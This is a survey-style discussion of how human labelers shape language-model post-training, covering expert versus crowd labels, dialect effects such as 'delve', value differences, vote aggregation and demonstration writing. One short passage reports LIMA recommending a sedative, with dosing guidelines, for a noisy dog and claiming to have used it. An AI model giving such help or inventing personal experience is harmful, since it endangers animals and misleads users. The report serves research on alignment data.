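| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

In the first round, MFA readers preferred the human passages, while general readers preferred the AI ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on the MFA readers' choices would score the AI passages about 1.0 lower than the human ones, while one trained on the general readers' choices would score them about 0.3 higher. The groups differed partly because MFA readers tended to reject passages that AI-detection software could identify, while general readers didn't penalize them. Clichés explained some of the MFA readers' tendency to reject these passages.

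The MFA readers also agreed with one another far more. On the quality of the first-round passages, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.41, against 0.08 for general readers. (Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.) The general readers' low agreement probably reflects varied tastes rather than random clicking, since as a group they clearly leaned toward the AI.

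Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned models on authors' books, not on either group's choices. Their study therefore shows what each group would reward, but how training on those choices would affect a model remains an inference. The MFA readers may also have been somewhat partial to the kind of writing their programs teach.

### Specialist labelers in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3

NVIDIA used specialist labelers on a much larger scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 labelers in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied general labelers, people with relevant degrees for science and mathematics tasks, and people with software engineering experience for coding tasks. Another vendor, Translated, supplied fluent speakers of 13 languages other than English. Each item had three to five labelers, who could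 search the web but not use language models.

The researchers trained reward models on different parts of the data and tested how often the models picked the correct answer from a pair. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are two collections of such pairs.

| Training data | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 63.1% | 59.5% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
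| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 68.5% | 66.7% | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 65.5% | 54.8% | 73.5% | 72.0% |

The reward model trained on the software engineers' data judged code worse than the one trained on the science data on both tests, despite the engineers' expertise in code. On JudgeBench, it also did worse than the model trained on the general data. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they instructed the engineers to consider comments and coding style, while both tests measure only whether the code works. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the instructions mattered more than the labelers' experience. However, JudgeBench has only 42 coding questions, so the 12-point gap between the science and code models is a difference of five answers.

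The science data did about as well overall as the general data, with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. The labelers' expertise may explain this, but the science prompts were also different, so it's unclear whether the labelers or the prompts made the difference.

Using specialists also did not prevent a bias toward length. A reward model trained on the general, science and code data together picked a concise correct answer over a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual data, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The multilingual labelers came from a different vendor, judged different prompts and used the "slightly better" options more often. Wang and colleagues wonder whether Scale AI, which supplied the other labelers, had trained them, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. Labels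 from experts hired through a vendor may therefore also reflect the vendor's habits.

### The missing experiment

A clean test would have experts and crowd workers label the same answers, then compare two models that differ only in which set of labels they were trained on. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such study, although one may exist.

Crowd workers and screened subject experts judged the same pairs of answers in MultiPref, a public dataset, so the two groups can be compared directly. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the dataset to train reward models, but drew one label per item at random, regardless of the labeler's group. *RE-PO* used it to estimate the reliability of individual labelers.

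*Whose Gold?* (2026) ranked language models by experts' labels and then by crowd workers' labels. The two rankings were identical in MultiPref and in a second dataset, so a laboratory that only wants to know which of a few models is best may gain little from experts. But disagreements about single items can cancel out in a ranking of a few models, and a reward model learns from the single items. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so the two sets of labels aren't interchangeable for single items. *Whose Gold?* only conjectures that this affects reward model training.

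Some AI companies have favored specialists before the question is settled. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 labelers, whom it calls AI tutors, as it cut back on generalists, and that it planned to make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger. Wang and colleagues mention xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that still hire specialists, and take this as a sign that specialists' labels are valuable. The hiring is a sign that the companies expect the labels to be valuable, but it doesn't show that the labels improved a model. A company might also prefer specialists for other reasons, such as AI having taken over the easier labeling.

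### The case for general workers

General workers are more like most of the people who will use the model. If a laboratory wants stories that the public enjoys, the judgments of the 516 general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study are better evidence than those of the 28 writers, even though the writers are more discerning.

General workers also cost less, so a laboratory can afford several judgments on each item. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid MFA readers $75 for ten quality comparisons, or $7.50 each. The same $7.50 would pay for half an hour of a general reader's time at the $15 an hour they paid. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons, and they acknowledged that this hid disagreements.

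Extra judgments can make up for some lack of skill. If each labeler is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. A majority of five is right 84% of the time, which is better than one expert who is right 80% of the time. This works only when labelers do better than chance. If each is right 45% of the time, because the wrong answer looks more impressive, a majority of three is right only 43% of the time. Voting also does little to correct an error that hardly anyone in the group can see, because the labelers' mistakes are then not independent.

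General workers can judge responses to many requests because the quality is easy to see. Most people can tell whether an email is polite, a summary runs over its word limit, or a list has the five ideas the user asked for, so paying a specialist to check these things would waste money.

### The case against experts

Experts know narrow fields, but prompts cover many subjects. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare long answers, on the grounds that non-experts can't reliably judge correctness, but it had only one expert each for chemistry, law and technology. Outside physics, a physicist is no more qualified than a crowd worker to judge most questions, and a question about the tax treatment of a medical device might need three different experts.

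Experts also disagree with one another. In the same study, kappa was 0.52 among three biologists, 0.50 between two physicists and 0.40 between two economists. Their written explanations show that they weighed qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy differently. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts on each MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time. People answering at random would disagree more often, because labelers could also call a tie, but this is still a lot of disagreement for labels that many researchers would treat as the correct answer.

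A laboratory that buys one expert opinion per item can't see where experts disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that researchers most often have only one expert to compare an LLM with, because experts are expensive. The reward model may also hide disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored two answers about as far apart when labelers disagreed about them as when they agreed, even when trained on every labeler's judgment. A model could therefore prefer one economist's answer to a disputed question as strongly as if economists agreed on it.

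The last objection is that each profession has its own taste in writing. MFA programs teach people to dislike certain kinds of prose, and lawyers and academics would probably reward caveats. A model trained on many of their judgments might become more accurate but also more tiresome to read. No experiment described here tested this, but the experts in *Style Over Substance* liked long answers, which is some reason for concern.

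### Matching labelers to tasks

The comparisons above suggest how a laboratory might put into practice Coyne's principle that a label's purpose decides who should give it. The laboratory should ask what a person needs in order to give the label correctly, and hire for that:

- If a careful person could settle the question by reading closely and searching the web, general workers will do. The laboratory should test them on sample items, give them enough time, and collect several judgments on each item.
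- If the question needs knowledge that a search won't supply, it should go to experts in that particular subject. They need clear instructions and a test as well, and at least two of them should label some of the same items.
- If the label is about what users enjoy, the labelers should resemble the users.
- If the label is about the company's own policy or tone, the labelers should agree with its designers on test cases, whatever degrees they have.

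The rule is hardest to apply to the items that most need an expert, because somebody has to sort the prompts before any expert sees them, and a confident wrong answer about two medicines may look like an easy case to that person. A laboratory can send experts a random sample of the items that general workers have already labeled, and move a whole subject to experts if the experts often overturn the majority label. But when two experts disagree as often as they did in MultiPref, an overturned label is only weak evidence that the general workers were wrong.

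Many answers also belong in more than one category. The pharmacist is well placed to judge whether the advice is safe, but may misjudge whether a worried patient would understand it. Collecting a separate label for each quality would solve this but multiply the cost. The laboratory also has to decide how many errors an expert must catch to justify paying them as much as several general workers, and without the missing experiment it can only guess how those errors would affect the model.

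## How labelers' language, country and values affect the model

Labelers also differ in where they live, which English they speak and what they believe. Companies often recruit them in countries with low wages. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) names Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines as places with known communities of labelers. These workers could pass on to a model both a way of writing and a view of what is rude, kind or right. Most of the public argument has been about writing, especially the use of one word.

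### The "delve" question

Scientists began using the word "delve" much more often after ChatGPT appeared. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It is one of 21 words they identified whose use rose sharply without an obvious cause and that ChatGPT used significantly more often than human authors did.

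In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested that labelers in countries like Nigeria, where companies like OpenAI outsource labeling, may have taught the models to write as they do. Formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary from American English. Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, called this "a pretty solid theory". Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, although that is a different job from picking the better-written answer.

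The theory is right only if "delve" is more common in these labelers' English, the labelers favored it in their work, and training carried that preference into the model.

Some evidence suggests that the habit arises in post-training. Juzek and Ward took 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten versions, and measured how predictable each set was for the pretrained and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. The pretrained model found the two sets about equally predictable, but ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable for the chat model (0.89 against 1.05, where lower means more predictable). This test doesn't isolate "delve" or separate the effect of demonstrations from that of preference comparisons.

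The link to Nigerian English is much weaker. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most national varieties, and found none in which their 21 words were especially common. Chooi did find "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian writing as in American, but the Nigerian figure is based on five occurrences in 400,000 words. We also don't know whether Nigerians labeled the relevant data. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) point out in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that InstructGPT learned mostly from English speakers in the US and Southeast Asia.

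### Do labelers prefer the words that models overuse?

Juzek and Ward first tried to answer this by asking 201 people from India to choose between two ChatGPT abstracts for the same paper, one with the overused words and one without. When the first sentence contained "delve", participants chose the abstract without the overused words about 58% of the time. Otherwise, they had no significant preference. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already saw "delve" as a sign of AI. If so, we can learn little from the result about what labelers liked before the word became notorious.

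Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), was larger and better designed. They had the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same abstracts, and listed the words that the tuned version used more. Use of "nuanced" rose more than eightyfold, and use of "underscore" almost thirtyfold. They then had the tuned model write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, and paired the one with the most of these words with the one with the fewest, matching the pair for length. They dropped every abstract that contained "delve" or any of the other most notorious words, so the experiment can't directly settle the question about "delve".

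One study recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa, to compare pairs of abstracts. Removing participants who failed attention checks or answered too fast left 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs. Participants preferred the abstract rich in overused words 52.4% of the time.

A preference this slight could still matter, because training can magnify it. But the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.01) suggests. That test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also ran an analysis that allows for repeated ratings by the same people and of the same abstracts. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The z-score of 33.2 that they report compares the share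 with zero, when it should be compared with 50%.

The study also has no comparison group. Readers in Ohio or Manchester might have chosen the same abstracts, so even a solid preference wouldn't show the influence of African English. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and give other possible explanations. Labelers tend to be young and may prefer words that are gaining popularity, as nearly all of the overused words were before ChatGPT. People skimming an unfamiliar text may also treat certain words as a sign of quality. The experiment is a poor test of the skimming explanation, because the attention and speed checks removed nearly half of the participants, presumably those who skimmed most.

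### Two Llama models and a vendor's exit from Nigeria

Chooi looked for the labelers' influence in finished models. Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria between Meta's releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If Nigerians had helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, post-training should have moved only Llama 2 toward Nigerian English.

Chooi had the pretrained and tuned versions of both models answer the same sets of prompts, and counted every pair of adjacent words in the answers. The next step was to measure how far these counts were from those in a collection of Nigerian writing and a collection of American English. The measure, Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For each model, Chooi calculated

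Δ = distance from American English − distance from Nigerian English

and then subtracted the pretrained model's Δ from the tuned model's. A positive result means that post-training moved the model toward Nigerian English, relative to American English.

The two pretrained models had similar values of Δ. Post-training moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 a smaller distance away from it. Llama 2 also came to favor "it is" and "is not", where Llama 3.1 favored "it's". Chooi connects this to the prestige of formal English in Nigeria, where most people learn the language at school. Chooi argues that if post-training simply made models more formal, both models should have dropped their contractions.

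The design is clever, but it depends on a lot of assumptions. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI for these models, partly from Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company. Even if Meta did, Nigerians may not have worked on the Llama 2 data. Meta also changed much else between the two models, including the demonstrations and the training algorithm, and may have wanted the newer one to sound more casual. With only one model from before the closure and one from after, the comparison can't separate these causes.

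The text collections are a problem too. The word pairs that mark the "American" side include "do you", "I was" and "and then", which look more like signs of conversation or storytelling than of American English. Chooi acknowledges that the two collections may differ in subject matter as well as style, but found no better-matched collections.

The result for "delve" itself is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Word pairs containing "delve" appeared 12 times in the tuned Llama 3.1's answers and 7 times in the tuned Llama 2's, from similar amounts of text. Llama 2 had the larger relative increase over its pretrained version, but that version produced only one such pair. Chooi draws no conclusion about "delve" from such small numbers, which seems right.

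Nigerian or Kenyan labelers may be the reason language models use "delve" so often, but nobody has shown this. The most helpful experiment would be one Chooi describes, which trains identical models with the same supervised fine-tuning on the judgments of labelers from different English-speaking populations.

### How much people's values differ

We know more about how labelers' values differ, because researchers can ask them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss values and controversial issues. Participants rated up to four answers at a time on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

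Participants mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were split on whether it should reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and scores spread across much of the scale. Their survey responses were also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers, so a laboratory can't rely on people's stated principles to learn which answers they prefer.

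PRISM has samples matched to the US and UK censuses on age, gender and ethnicity. It is less representative of the rest of the world, because all participants spoke English and worked through one online platform, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

### Training on one group's ratings

Testing whether such differences reach the model requires training on them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with ratings from 1,095 people from the US and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. To give participants plenty to disagree about, the researchers used a model without safety training and told it to answer some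 prompts as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, so in this study a labeler's country mattered less than their gender, politics or ethnicity. But both countries are rich and Western, and comparing Germany with Nigeria, for example, might give quite different results.

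In the first of four training experiments, Ali and colleagues used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Each side of a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers repeated the experiment on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results:

| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference between the models |
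|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Share of answers with emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White instead of Black participants' | Share of answers with emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

These effects are small but statistically significant, and they are the best evidence here that labelers' backgrounds can change a model, because the amounts of data were equal. Training on one group's toxicity ratings instead of another's did not significantly change the model's emotional awareness, and switching between groups' emotional awareness ratings did not significantly change its toxicity.

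It is less clear what the differences mean. Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. More generous rating alone can't explain this, because DPO uses only the order of two answers, which stays the same if a person adds a point to both.

The way the researchers built the pairs may have contributed to this. They describe the chosen answer as the one with the higher rating, but don't explain how they matched ratings from different people. Since each participant saw only five randomly drawn answers, many pairs probably compared one person's rating with another's. An answer could then be chosen because its rater was more generous.

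GPT-4o-mini scored all the trained models. Two human experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time. Random scoring errors would largely cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias would not. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more like White liberals do, models trained on White or liberal ratings will score higher for that reason alone. We therefore can't conclude that these groups produced more emotionally aware models. To test that, the researchers would have needed people from each group to judge the finished models.

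### Tuned models and the rest of the world

Ryan and colleagues studied how tuning had changed the usefulness of four widely used chat models to people in different countries. In one test, the model had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English gave a partner hints about the word.

The pretrained models did badly with American, Nigerian and Indian English, at about 5% or 8% correct. Supervised fine-tuning of one of them, Mistral, raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. The preference training that followed made much less difference.

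Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of representative samples from seven countries. Tuning moved all four models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany or Australia.

Only one of the four models, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preferences, so American labelers may not explain the shift in the other three. GPT-4 supplied the preference judgments for those models, and their shift could have come from GPT-4, from the demonstrations, or from both. If Chooi is right, Llama 2 Chat moved toward Nigerian English but away from Nigerian opinion, relative to the US in both cases, though the two studies used different sizes of the model. One speculative explanation is that labelers' writing habits and the laboratory's instructions affect different parts of the model's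 behavior.

The language of the demonstrations has clearer effects. Tülu 2's developers meant to train it, one of the four models, on English, but about 13% of its demonstrations were in other languages, mostly because they included users' conversations with ChatGPT. Tülu got better at answering questions in most of the nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose demonstrations were 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of them. All four models got worse in Bengali. Tülu's data had 71 Bengali examples and Zephyr's had none. Tülu and Zephyr started from different pretrained models, but Starling started from the same one as Zephyr, had demonstrations in a greater mix of languages, and also improved in most languages.

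### When all the answers share an outlook

A laboratory could recruit labelers from every country and still learn little about their values if the answers it shows them are too alike. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a labeler who wanted a faith-based one can only choose the best of those four.

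Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens with ordinary requests. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that the researchers selected to differ along two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

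People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but the 21 language models the team tested did not. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned secular and self-expressive, a range that covered only 41% of the human participants. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of these sets included at least one that leaned traditional. Making the model's word choices more random didn't reliably make its answers more varied in these values.

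The researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", instead of drawing four answers independently. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

They then tested whether this affects training by using PRISM's prompts to try to teach models each of the four outlooks in turn. With independently drawn answers, even PRISM's own answers from 21 models, fine-tuning barely changed the model, and it beat its original version only about half the time. With the deliberately varied answers, the fine-tuned model won around 70 to 90% of the time. An AI judge both picked the preferred answers and scored the results. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn preferences when the answers differ, but not how well this works with real labelers, whose choices are less consistent.

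Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labelers in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on the same answers differ. This kind of data is expensive to collect, and labelers were paid $28 to $90 an hour, compared with £9 for PRISM.

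### What happens to a split vote

Once labelers disagree, the laboratory has to decide what to record. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B, and let p be the reward model's estimate of the chance that a labeler picks A. If the laboratory keeps every vote, the average loss is

−0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = 0.6, which gives a reward gap of 0.41, the same as the six-to-four split over the rap lyric. If the laboratory records only the majority's choice, the loss is −ln(p), which keeps falling as p approaches 1. It falls from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.05 at a gap of 3, so training keeps widening the gap, and only other comparisons or a limited number of training steps will stop it.

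Choosing one vote per item at random instead means that, across many similar items, about 60% of the recorded votes will favor A. Training therefore still moves the reward model toward 0.41, but with less data.

Ali and colleagues' third experiment compared these methods and two others, using the toxicity ratings. On average, about three people had rated each answer. The table adds the approximate number of labels that each method leaves, which follows from the size of the dataset and how often participants disagreed:

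| How the ratings were combined | Labels left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average them | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also provided three times as many labels as majority voting and about twenty times as many as the unanimous set, so the amount of data could explain much of the difference.

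Two other comparisons in the table also suggest that the quantity of ratings matters. Picking one rating at random doesn't favor the majority, yet it did far worse than keeping them all. Averaging discards the disagreement by leaving a single number for each answer, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating. This may be because averaging reduces the influence of any one careless or eccentric rater.

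This was also a hard test for majority voting, because three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings. The researchers broke such ties at random, so their majority vote was partly a random pick, and majority voting and random picking had similar results. A majority would mean more with ten labelers choosing between two answers.

The second experiment, on rating scales, has a similar problem. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. But participants used only the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their ratings afterwards. They dropped all neutral ratings for the yes-or-no version, and merging "agree" with "strongly agree" turns some differences into ties, which can't produce a pair for DPO. In a fair test, different people would use different scales. Still, it seems sensible to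 collect the finer ratings, because a laboratory can merge them later.

The fourth experiment trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. It compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and improved emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and improved emotional awareness by 0.029. GRPO has to score new answers that no participant has rated, and the researchers don't explain where those scores came from, so this is weak evidence about GRPO in general.

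In the same experiment, DPO on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, considerably more than training on both toxicity and emotional awareness did. It also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, not significantly less than training on emotional awareness itself. Adding the second value to the data weakened the reduction in toxicity here and had little measurable benefit.

### One standard or several

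As Coyne argues, whether to preserve disagreement among labelers depends first on what the label is for. When labelers are applying a company's own rule, the company has little reason to keep the votes of those who misread it. A single standard is also easier to explain, and users can hold the company to it. But for a question like whether a joke is cruel, the minority may have noticed something the majority had no reason to notice, and discarding their votes loses that information.

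In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that laboratories can't avoid the problem by finding a better way to combine safety labels. They found that labels in safety datasets contradict one another, and that existing methods of combining them leave the contradictions in place. These methods also erase differences that appear only when traits such as ethnicity and gender are considered together.

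Keeping every vote also doesn't mean that the finished model will reflect them, because a low β magnifies the majority's preference. If a model starts out equally likely to give A or B and the reward gap is 0.41 in A's favor, training with β = 0.1 leaves it giving A 98% of the time. Users who share the minority's preference for B will see it only 2% of the time, even though the reward model recorded that preference accurately.

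*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes training several reward functions instead of one and using each to train a separate model. If 60% of labelers prefer one response to another, about 60% of the reward functions should score it higher. The method doesn't require information about the labelers' identities or groups. A laboratory that used it would still have to decide which model answers which user.

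A user's demographic group is a poor guide to what that user will find toxic. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within a single group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so two women or two conservatives often disagreed. A model trained on the average conservative's ratings would therefore suit many conservatives badly.

Counting votes also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose six people rate answer A one point above B, while the other four find A insulting and rate it three points below. A wins the vote, but B's average rating is 0.6 points higher. Rating sliders like PRISM's can record this, although Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 80 may mean different things to different people.

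A laboratory that isn't sure which approach it will want is safest storing every individual judgment, along with the labeler's language, country and an anonymous identifier. It can compute a majority from those records at any time, but if it stores only the majority, it can't recover the individual votes. It could also use the records to compare how labelers from different countries judge the same answers, the comparison missing from the argument about "delve".

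## Asking people to write model answers

When none of a model's answers is good enough, the laboratory needs a person to write one. It then has to decide where the prompts come from, whether the writer writes from scratch, how long the answers should be, which sources the writer may use, and how to check the finished answers.

### What a demonstration can and cannot teach

Suppose a pretrained model answers in the format a laboratory wants once in 10,000 tries. A labeler comparing two of its outputs at a time would see that format in about one comparison in 5,000, so teaching it through comparisons would be far too slow. A demonstration written by a person contains the right text, including the marker that ends the answer, so the model learns the format, the tone and when to stop.

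Fine-tuning can work with very few examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 single-turn demonstrations. Adding 30 multi-turn conversations raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

LIMA was less reliable at refusing unsafe requests. Thirteen of its 1,000 training examples showed how to turn down a request and explain why. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user asked for something to slip into a noisy dog's food, it recommended a sedative and gave dosing guidelines.

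Demonstrations can also show how to reason, by setting out each step before the result. But Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists a shortage of good worked solutions among the obstacles to teaching models mathematics.

A demonstration doesn't show how bad the alternatives are. Suppose the right dose is "10", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.5 and gives "ten" and "100" 0.25 each. The loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, and training lowers the probabilities of "ten" and "100" equally, even though "ten" is harmless and "100" is a tenfold overdose. A labeler comparing answers could have marked "100" as far worse.

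The loss also doesn't reward a model for improving on what the labeler wrote. The *Llama 2* team compared 180 handwritten answers with those of a model trained on such answers. To its surprise, the model's answers were often as good, so the team moved its effort to collecting comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the final InstructGPT model about 73% of the time over one trained only on demonstrations. The final model had also trained on many more prompts, so the comparisons may not explain the whole difference.

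### Where the prompts come from

OpenAI needed prompts for InstructGPT before it had a model that customers would send instructions to, so its labelers wrote them. Some were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on uses that customers had described when they joined a waiting list. Labelers also wrote instructions with several question-and-answer pairs. The team could turn each of these into several demonstrations by using a different pair as the demonstration each time and keeping the others in the prompt as examples. This is why most of InstructGPT's demonstrations answer prompts from labelers, while customers supplied most of the prompts for its comparisons.

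| | InstructGPT | LIMA | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 11,295 from labelers, 1,430 from customers | 750 from web forums, 200 from the researchers, 50 from a public dataset | Labelers | Labelers and models |
| Answers | Labelers | Forum users and the researchers, plus the public dataset | Labelers | Mostly models |
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 1,000 | 27,540 | Over 2.7 million for code alone |

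Ready-made collections of prompts can miss what people want. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two compilations of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Labelers slightly preferred the outputs of the model trained on about 13,000 demonstrations. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering, but these tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

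*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) provides a cleaner test. It compared prompts people had typed into chatbots with prompts a model had made up, using the same model to answer both. With 49,052 examples of each kind, using human prompts instead of made-up ones raised the trained model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 5.61 to 6.20. With 200,000 examples and a different answering model, the score rose from 5.82 to 6.50. A laboratory can therefore benefit from human prompts even if no person writes the answers.

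### Writing from scratch or editing a draft

Llama 2's labelers wrote each prompt and its answer themselves. For Llama 3, Meta had labelers compare two model answers and improve the better one, by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. Meta trained the reward model to rank the edited answer first, the original choice second and the rejected answer last. The answers for supervised fine-tuning came mostly from models. For each labeler's prompt, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers and kept the one its reward model scored highest.

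Training a model on edited versions of its own answers preserves most of its style because of how the loss works. If a model trains on random samples of its own unedited answers, each token appears about as often as the model already predicted, so the parameter updates cancel out on average. When a labeler corrects one sentence of a draft, most of what the model learns therefore comes from that sentence. A labeler who writes an answer from scratch changes everything at once, including habits the laboratory didn't want to change. If the draft came from a different model, training teaches that model's style instead.

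*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) gives editing some indirect support. Its method selects, from several existing answers to a prompt, those that best match what the pretrained model would tend to write, and this improved supervised fine-tuning. But nobody seems to have compared models trained on answers people wrote with models trained on answers people edited, using the same prompts.

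Writers' habits show up in a model's outputs. Zhou and colleagues began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question, because early tests suggested that this helped. When a parent asked LIMA how a bright six-year-old could make friends, its answer opened with "That's great that your daughter is so smart!" The researchers also filtered out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, since these don't sound like an assistant. Even so, LIMA's reply about the dog included a claim to have used the sedative on dogs before. That claim could have come from pretraining or from the remaining examples. A writer's dialect and favorite words may carry over in the same way.

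Model-written drafts have recurring flaws too. Most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data came from models. In early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in the data, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them.

### Length, sources and review

In InstructGPT's demonstrations, the prompts that labelers wrote averaged 437 tokens and the answers to them 38, so answers made up only 8% of the text, compared with 37% for customers' prompts. If the loss covers only the answer, as in Llama 2, the model learns very little from long prompts with one-word answers for the computing power they use.

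*"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of training tokens, examples whose answers were long relative to their prompts reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts held-out answers, faster and further than other examples did. Lower perplexity is weak evidence that the model's own answers improve. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's answers got better as its perplexity rose, and InstructGPT's ratings kept improving long after its loss on held-out demonstrations had begun to rise. The result probably doesn't justify asking writers to pad their answers.

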